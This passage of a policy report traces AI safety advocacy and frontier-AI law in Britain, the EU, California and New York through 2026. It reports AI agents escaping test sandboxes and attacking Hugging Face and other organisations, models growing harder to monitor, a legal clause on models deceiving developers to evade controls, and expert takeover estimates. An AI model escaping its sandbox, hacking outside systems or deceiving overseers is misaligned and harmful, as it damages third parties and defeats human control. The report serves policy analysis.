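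Leicht also predicted that a movement would confuse the debate with proposals that no government could carry out. Rogers replied that specialists underestimate how well the public can follow a complicated subject. Other defenders of protest say that crowds can show politicians that voters want action and leave the drafting of laws to experts. This is a reasonable division of labor, but it only works if the protesters will accept what the experts write, and a group that wants a permanent ban may not.

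Both sides worry about polarization. De Simone said climate change had become partisan in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs", mainly through messages that appeal to both parties. ControlAI has done well at this so far. The signatories of the September letter include Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians. Campaigns that rely on one party are more vulnerable to its election losses. The Conservative Environment Network, a caucus of Conservative MPs, shrank from more than 130 members to 49 after the party lost the 2024 election.

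### The radical flank effect

Leicht's other objection was that popular campaigning "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Researchers who study protest call the confrontational part of a movement its radical flank, and they call its effect on support for the moderates the radical flank effect. The effect can be positive, if moderates look more reasonable beside people who block roads, or negative, if the public decides that the whole movement is unreasonable.

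*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one, even though the description of the moderate group stayed the same. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but radical demands did not. If that carries over to AI, Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI, but a call for a total ban would not by itself make a testing law look moderate. The experiments measured what people said just after reading a description, so they are weak evidence of how legislators would vote.

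Social Change Lab's example is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group declared that its direct action had failed. Social Change Lab nevertheless credits the protests with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups gained ground and policy changed. But gas prices also rose steeply around the same time, which gave politicians another reason to care about insulation.

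Rogers accepts that the effect can be harmful, particularly if protesters turn violent. The threat against OpenAI is the sort of event Leicht had in mind, and the groups involved could do little except condemn it.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

Charbel of CeSIA works mostly in private, but made a broad case for more persuasion in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Charbel argues that companies are failing to apply safety practices researchers already know about, and that governments don't force them to because few people in power believe AI could cause a catastrophe. Charbel therefore thinks an extra hour of advocacy would do more good than an extra hour of research.

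Charbel's figures vary in quality. CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Searching for exact words misses people who express the same concern differently, and a commenter found that about 7 percent of submissions raised some concern about losing control of AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Charbel also reports that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher.

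Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if companies and governments carry on roughly as now, and about 7 percent with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. He later raised the second figure to about 19 percent. These are one expert's guesses, and the second assumes that the agreement exists, so it can't be used to show that advocacy would produce one.

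Persuasion is also slow. Charbel cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that a single meeting with a minister's adviser achieves almost nothing. This may not conflict with ControlAI's success in nearly half its meetings, because politicians who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic, and signing a statement is easier than changing one's mind.

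Charbel doubts that campaigners could instead wait for an accident to persuade people, because people have to know in advance what a warning looks like and what to do about it. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026, Charbel found that officials' concern mostly did not extend beyond cyberattacks. The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that hasty laws could lock in a bad approach. Charbel's answer depends on thinking a catastrophe much more likely than Ball does.

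The British case is a problem for the essay's argument. Burnham told MPs that AI had reached a tipping point, and the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become the norm. The government still refused to legislate, and Reynolds said this was because Britain depends on foreign models. A minister can believe everything ControlAI says about extinction and still find that reason convincing. Charbel reserves the top level of political will for people who push for safety even when that requires sacrifices, and counts roughly three of them in the US Congress, but it is unclear whether more briefings would create more of them.

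### Attention and law

AI safety got far more attention in Britain in 2026 than before. Burnham's AI minister attends cabinet (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). In September peers called for an emergency "kill switch", according to Kelly (2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). A week later Parliament's human rights committee asked for a new AI safety law (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the rules, including the lack of any statutory power to examine models.

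Campaigners can't take all the credit. In July OpenAI revealed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped and attacked another company, Hugging Face, and reports of agents breaching government systems followed. Those incidents would have alarmed politicians without any campaign, but ControlAI contributed by having supporters in Parliament and wording ready when they happened. According to its *Campaign Statement*, it had already given the prime minister's office a full draft bill.

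The campaigns have had much less effect on the law itself. In October ministers proposed their own addition to the cyber bill that Sobel had tried to amend. Smith, a critic, wrote that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalize those that refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported a narrower stated purpose, which was to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation to follow. Sobel's amendment may have encouraged ministers, but so may the summer's incidents, and the proposal did not ban or pause anything.

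An older British campaign did turn attention into law. In May 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, which demanded a binding national climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. Eighteen months into the campaign, the government announced a climate bill, which became law in November 2008. Friends of the Earth had more than 100 staff, and most people already accepted that climate change was real. Its request was also easier in one respect, because Britain could limit its own emissions without losing access to a technology that only foreign companies could supply.

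## The European Union's AI Act

The EU already has the kind of binding law on frontier models that campaigners in Britain want. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply. The Commission's first draft of the Act contained none of these duties.

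### How general-purpose models entered the law

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about the uses of AI. The draft would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. But a general-purpose model has no particular use until someone builds a product on it, so its developer would have had almost no obligations under the draft. A small company that turned the model into a hiring tool would have been responsible for a system it had not trained and could not fully inspect.

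The Future of Life Institute began lobbying EU institutions to close this gap in 2021, more than a year before it published its pause letter. In November 2021, Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed exempting general-purpose systems. France took over the presidency in 2022 and proposed instead that these systems meet some of the high-risk requirements. On December 6, 2022, the Council adopted a position that covered general-purpose AI but left the details to a later decision by the Commission. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so the governments had done most of this work before the public was paying attention.

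Companies were also lobbying early. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. Time published the paper in June 2023.

ChatGPT made Parliament more ambitious. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, were steering the bill. Less than four weeks after the pause letter, they and ten other members replied with their own open letter. They thought parts of the pause letter alarmist but shared its main concern, and they promised rules for very powerful AI. In June 2023 Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a position that would have required developers of "foundation models", roughly the same as general-purpose models, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. Public attention probably helped to turn a promise of later rules into specific duties, although these models were already on the agenda.

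### France, Germany and Italy object

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to settle on one text in closed negotiations. By late October 2023 they were close to agreeing on a scheme with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most capable. On November 10, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models at a technical meeting, and Parliament's representatives walked out.

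About a week later, Reuters obtained a joint paper in which the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do, where it fails and how its makers tested it. Nobody would face penalties at first, though governments could add them later if developers broke the code. The three governments thought the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. They also feared that untested rules would hold back Europe's developers.

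The best known of these were Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Mistral had unusually good access to the French government. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, had become an adviser to the company and owned shares in it. In June 2023 he helped organize an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that Parliament's version would damage European competitiveness. That September the prime minister appointed O and Mistral's chief executive to a committee advising the government on generative AI.

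Supporters of binding duties replied that only a model's developer can examine its training or correct a dangerous ability at the source. If the law exempted developers, the burden would fall on the companies that built products on their models, most of them much smaller.

The count of Commission meetings that Charbel cites, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society, comes from *Byte by byte*, a November 2023 report by Corporate Europe Observatory. The report counted only meetings that commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of departments had to disclose, so it missed meetings with the lower-ranking officials who did much of the drafting. It also missed the last weeks of the negotiations.

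Although the figures show that companies had far more access to the Commission, it supported binding duties for the most capable models. The main resistance came from national governments, whose meetings the count did not cover. The figures therefore don't show that access decided the outcome.

The negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023, after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Developers of these models must do the following:

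- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior;
- assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules;
- protect the model against theft and other cyberattacks.

The three governments got their codes, but as a way to meet binding duties rather than replace them. President Macron complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented, but France joined the other 26 governments in approving the text in February 2024. Later that month, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in it. The partnership made the case for sparing Europe's independent developers look weaker, though it doesn't prove that Mistral had argued in bad faith.

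### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but it doesn't say how many tests are enough or who should run them. The Code of Practice supplies this detail. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on July 10, 2025.

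Access was unequal here too. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl reported that the large developers had their own workshops with the lead drafters, while most other participants could do little more in the main meetings than submit and upvote written questions. All participants could comment on the drafts in writing.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must write a safety framework, much like the ones California now requires, and must normally send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The report must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company decides in advance how much risk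 it will accept and then shows that the model stays below that level.

The company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed or it can't find anyone qualified. If a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, the company must report it within two days. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. Companies still set their own limits, so a developer that tolerates more risk can write a looser framework, but the AI Office can object if it thinks the framework falls short of the law.

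About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 1, 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign either.

Meta's refusal to sign did not free it from the Act, since a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Signing is more convenient, because the Commission has said that for signatories it will mainly check whether they follow the code, and that other companies can expect more questions. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine. But signing doesn't make a company legally safe. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline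 that its researchers updated in October 2026, notes that only official technical standards create a presumption of compliance, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

This arrangement is stronger than the usual threat of regulation, which relies on companies fearing a law that may never pass. A developer that leaves the code still faces the same duties and fines.

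### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. That July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the Act, covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of an influential report on Europe's weak competitiveness, called for a pause on the high-risk rules only. The American government also objected to European technology rules, and President Trump threatened tariffs over them.

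The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on November 19, proposed to delay the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. It would also have replaced companies' duty to train their staff in AI with a request that governments encourage such training. Parliament and the Council dropped the flexible start date and made the final deadlines the fixed start dates. They also kept the companies' training duty but weakened it.

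| Rule | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels from AI generators already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure that staff know enough | Companies must take measures to support learning |
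| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | No delay |
| Fines for developers of these models | From August 2026 | No delay |

Industry pressure doesn't fully explain the delays. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, attributes them to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Companies would have struggled to comply with rules whose technical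 details did not exist, but the EU could have written interim guidance, as it did for models.

Some of the changes were more than delays. The training duty, which had applied since February 2025, is now weaker, although the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* concludes that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI that only improves a machine's performance or convenience. Companies with such products may never face the high-risk rules.

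The law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act excessive, thought the changes did far too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called them "more cosmetic than real" and thought the EU had mainly bought itself time. This judgment, from a critic who wanted deeper cuts, suggests that most of the high-risk rules survive on paper. They are still vulnerable because opponents have until December 2027 to seek another delay.

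Legislators added the new ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal, after a public outcry in January 2026 over sexualized images of real people that users had made with xAI's chatbot Grok. Public pressure therefore tightened the Act while companies were getting other parts of it delayed.

### Why the model duties survived

The companies that asked for a pause in July 2025 got one for the rules on high-risk systems but not for the rules on models. Parliament and the Council had already held their final votes when OpenAI disclosed the first of the summer's escapes by AI agents in July 2026, so the escapes cannot explain the difference.

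A more likely reason is that the two sets of rules affect very different numbers of companies. The high-risk rules reach banks, hospitals, manufacturers and employers across Europe, and each can complain to its national government. The strictest model duties apply to a handful of developers, most of them American, and nearly all the largest had signed the code by the time the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The code was also finished, so nobody could argue that developers lacked instructions.

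Low compliance costs may also have helped. Leading developers already did much of what the duties require, so they had less to gain from fighting them than a manufacturer facing new certification would. Still, the code goes beyond those companies' usual practice, particularly in its rules on outside evaluation.

The model duties also remained after several of the people who had worked for them left office. After the 2024 European elections, which moved Parliament to the right, Tudorache was no longer a member. Thierry Breton, the commissioner who had defended binding rules for models, resigned that September. When a new Commission then proposed the Omnibus, it did not try to delay the model duties. This is partly because the duties were already in a statute, though the high-risk rules were in the same statute and were still delayed.

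### The first months of enforcement

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) put the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus also gave the office more enforcement powers.

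The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. It asked developers around the world about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. A separate set of requests covered copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and thinks the office now expects developers to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

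The agents' escapes were the AI Office's first hard case. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that one of its models had broken into three outside organizations during testing. Benifei complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, though Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both companies then voluntarily handed over documents. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

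According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, CeSIA and other groups urged EU leaders to use every available power if necessary, up to fines and removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves, so the EU needs the capacity to check those statements.

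By December 6 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened either. They could begin that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had also drafted procedural rules under which certain steps in an investigation would restart the five-year time limit for fines, with a maximum of ten years. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, counted six such steps.

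The companies have a serious legal defense, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the companies' reading prevails, the Act, which survived intense lobbying, won't cover the stage at which these models escaped.

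## California and New York: from a veto to two laws

The EU's AI Act may not cover a model that its developer is still testing. S.B. 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered such a model because the bill's first duties applied before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed S.B. 53, a milder bill by the same state senator. In December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after insisting on changes that made it closely resemble S.B. 53.

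### What S.B. 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote S.B. 1047. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, which in California means they helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. The sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that released the 2023 statement on extinction; Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security California Action, which mostly works on economic policy.

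The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill barred release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. It also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to find out which customers intended to train a covered model. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

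The bill's central requirement was that developers take reasonable care, the standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. A court would have judged whether a developer had been careful enough, partly by comparing its precautions with those of companies that had similarly powerful models. The developer would not have had to guarantee that its model was safe. The attorney general could have sued for damages or a court order, and also for a penalty tied to the cost of training the model if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

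Open models were the hardest case for S.B. 1047, because once a company such as Meta publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Under the bill, someone who spent more than $10 million retraining a covered model became responsible for the result, but the original developer still had to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications. The shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control. Opponents thought companies would stop publishing weights anyway, because they could not foresee what strangers would do with them.

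### The campaign and the veto

Both sides campaigned in public. Elon Musk backed the bill, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill, which most of those companies opposed. More than 125 actors, directors and musicians, including Mark Ruffalo and J.J. Abrams, sent their own letter.

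OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed it. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the bill would harm universities, small companies and open models.

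Newsom could learn little from the polls. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found between 59 and 70 percent support in three polls of Californians. The California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. Results that depend this much on wording suggest that few people had a settled opinion. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) relied on the more favorable results. Even if those were accurate, Californians had no direct way to punish Newsom for a veto, because he could not run for governor again.

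In August, Wiener made large concessions, partly in response to criticism from Anthropic. He dropped a proposed new division of a state agency, removed criminal penalties for lying to regulators, and limited the main fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main objections. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller ones proved equally dangerous. It also applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions", whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. The second objection applies better to hiring software than to the dangers Wiener had in mind, because a model that can help design a biological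 weapon is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window.

Newsom also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He rejected the argument that California had no role in the matter, writing that the state would not abandon its responsibility and that "safety protocols must be adopted". Wiener could hold him to these statements the following year. In a statement on its website, the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for the veto and said it also expected more work on standards in 2025.

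### The expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Three people led the working group that would help decide what should replace the bill: Li, one of the bill's best-known academic critics; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

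Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published the group's conclusions in June 2025, after taking comments on a draft. They did not argue for or against any bill. Their approach was "trust but verify", which meant making companies disclose more and then giving other people the means to check it. They favored:

- published information about how companies assess and reduce risks;
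- legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models;
- a system for reporting harmful incidents, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users;
- thresholds that officials can revise as the technology changes.

Newsom had said that regulation must be based on "empirical evidence and science". The experts agreed, but they counted modeling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harms that had already occurred. They cited, for example, the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. This broader definition of evidence made it harder to argue that California should wait for an AI disaster before passing a law.

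Wiener had introduced S.B. 53 before the report came out. The bill began with two of the less disputed parts of S.B. 1047, protection for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0. After the report came out, he added requirements for published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits.

The industry then won further cuts to the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes, most of which came in the last weeks of the session. Wiener removed the audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. He raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and some kinds of incident now counted only if they caused actual harm.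 The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### The two bills compared

| Provision | S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | S.B. 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | No general duty of care; liability for failing to publish, report or follow one's own framework |
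| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Optional, but developers must disclose how far they use outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | Published with redactions; must meet the reasonable-care standard | Published with redactions; the developer sets its own limits |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly after actual harm; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
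| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees whose job is to manage critical safety risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 percent for repeat violations, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $500 million in computing power to train, S.B. 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for later ones. Under S.B. 53, the model's developer faces a fine of $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to affect when it releases the model.

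S.B. 53 still turns a voluntary commitment into a duty, because a company that publishes a safety framework must now follow it or face a fine. However, the company can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. The law therefore makes it risky for a developer to misstate its precautions, but it sets no minimum standard for them.

S.B. 53 goes further than S.B. 1047 in some respects. Large developers must regularly send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, since a model can be dangerous before its public release. The law also names a model's escape from its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk, which S.B. 1047 did not do explicitly.

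Anthropic supported the bill. In a letter reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. It contrasted the requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in S.B. 1047. Anthropic worried that without a law, competition might lead companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. On that view, a law that requires only current practice is still useful because it stops companies from doing less.

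The trade associations were harder to satisfy. They argued against the bill by quoting the expert report, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies can build powerful models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. S.B. 53 uses a revenue threshold anyway. The associations also wanted developers to have 60 days to correct violations before any penalty.

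Newsom's first objection to S.B. 1047 applies at least as strongly to the law he signed. S.B. 53 keeps the same computing threshold and exempts developers with less revenue from most of its duties. In May 2026, CSIS identified only three models above the threshold in public estimates, all from OpenAI and xAI, though companies seldom disclose how much computing power they use. When he signed the law, Newsom praised its balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive, according to Tech Policy Press. When he vetoed S.B. 1047, he was probably more concerned about the burden on companies than about which models the bill left out.

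### New York's RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, three months before California passed S.B. 53. The New York bill was stronger. It barred developers from releasing unsafe models and gave them 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also required annual safety reviews and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

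Besides signing or vetoing a bill, New York's governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" with the sponsor and legislative leaders, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor then signs the original bill, and the legislature passes the agreed changes the next year. Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to propose replacing the RAISE Act's entire text with a near copy of S.B. 53.

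According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul at first treated the proposal as her best offer, and the talks stalled. The sponsors eventually won back the 72-hour deadline, which begins once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. They also won a new state office to oversee the law, with broader authority than California gave its agencies. Companies must explain in detail how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them, as in California.

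The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a threshold based on computing cost, which would have covered companies that spend heavily on training but have little revenue. The maximum fine for repeat violations fell to $3 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The final law doesn't protect whistleblowers, although an early version did.

Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). The order gave Hochul a reason to stay close to California, since the administration objected to companies facing different rules in every state. It also gave her an opponent, and in a post on X quoted by City & State, she accused Washington of not caring whether AI hurt people and said that she did.

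Some in the industry had argued that S.B. 53 should be the upper limit for state laws. Bores, whom an industry-backed super PAC was then trying to keep out of Congress, said the deal proved S.B. 53 was "merely a first step". New York's law did go further than California's on the reporting deadline and the new office, but it matched California's on liability, shutdown and audits.

### Did experts succeed where a campaign had failed?

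This history can be read as a win for insider access. A loud campaign with Hollywood signatures ended in a veto. The governor then asked three respected academics for advice, and a year later California had a law, S.B. 53. It followed much of the academics' report, which both Anthropic and the Assembly committee used to justify it.

But S.B. 1047 also had expert support, including from two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Wiener wrote both bills, and two of S.B. 1047's three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored S.B. 53. S.B. 53 departs from the report where companies objected most. The report called third-party evaluation a key instrument, but Wiener had to remove the audits. That the legislature followed the experts on disclosure but not on verification suggests that expertise did not decide the outcome.

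The working group was probably more influential because Newsom had appointed it. He could reject Hinton's advice with few consequences, but ignoring a report he had commissioned himself would have been awkward. Li's involvement also made it hard to dismiss the report as the work of S.B. 1047's supporters.

The other explanation is that S.B. 1047 made S.B. 53 look reasonable. Anthropic's letter supports this, because in it the company praises S.B. 53 by comparing it with S.B. 1047. The veto also pushed Newsom into saying publicly that California needed safety protocols, which he might never have done if Wiener had started with a modest disclosure bill. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), published on the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action took credit for bringing AI safety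 "to forefront of a national movement." The claim has some merit, although groups tend to say such things after a defeat.

There are reasons to doubt that the failed earlier bill helped S.B. 53 pass. In experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, a radical demand did not increase support for moderates. The largest trade associations fought S.B. 53 until the end of the session and obtained more cuts, rather than treating it as a relief. And because the bill mostly requires what leading companies already do, it might have passed without the earlier one.

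New York offers a partial comparison, since Governor Hochul had not vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill or appointed an expert panel to replace one. New York still passed nearly the same law as California because Hochul could copy it. This suggests that once one large state has a law the industry accepts, a governor elsewhere can adopt it without repeating the fight. Because of the copying, New York also can't be counted as a second, independent success for insider access or public pressure.

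The campaign for S.B. 1047 probably made a California law likely, and the working group was probably responsible for much of S.B. 53's content. Neither explains what S.B. 53 leaves out. The shutdown requirement, the audits, the duty of care and the large fines all disappeared after companies objected, and in both states the governor had the power to insist on changes.

### What the laws had done by December 2026

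S.B. 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic had published a compliance framework for it the month before. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in violation of its own safety commitments. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the case could become the law's first test and expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

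The larger test of S.B. 53 came in July, when models that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face. The law did not require OpenAI to tell the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless the deception occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED treated OpenAI's test as falling under that exclusion, which is debatable because the company was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it.

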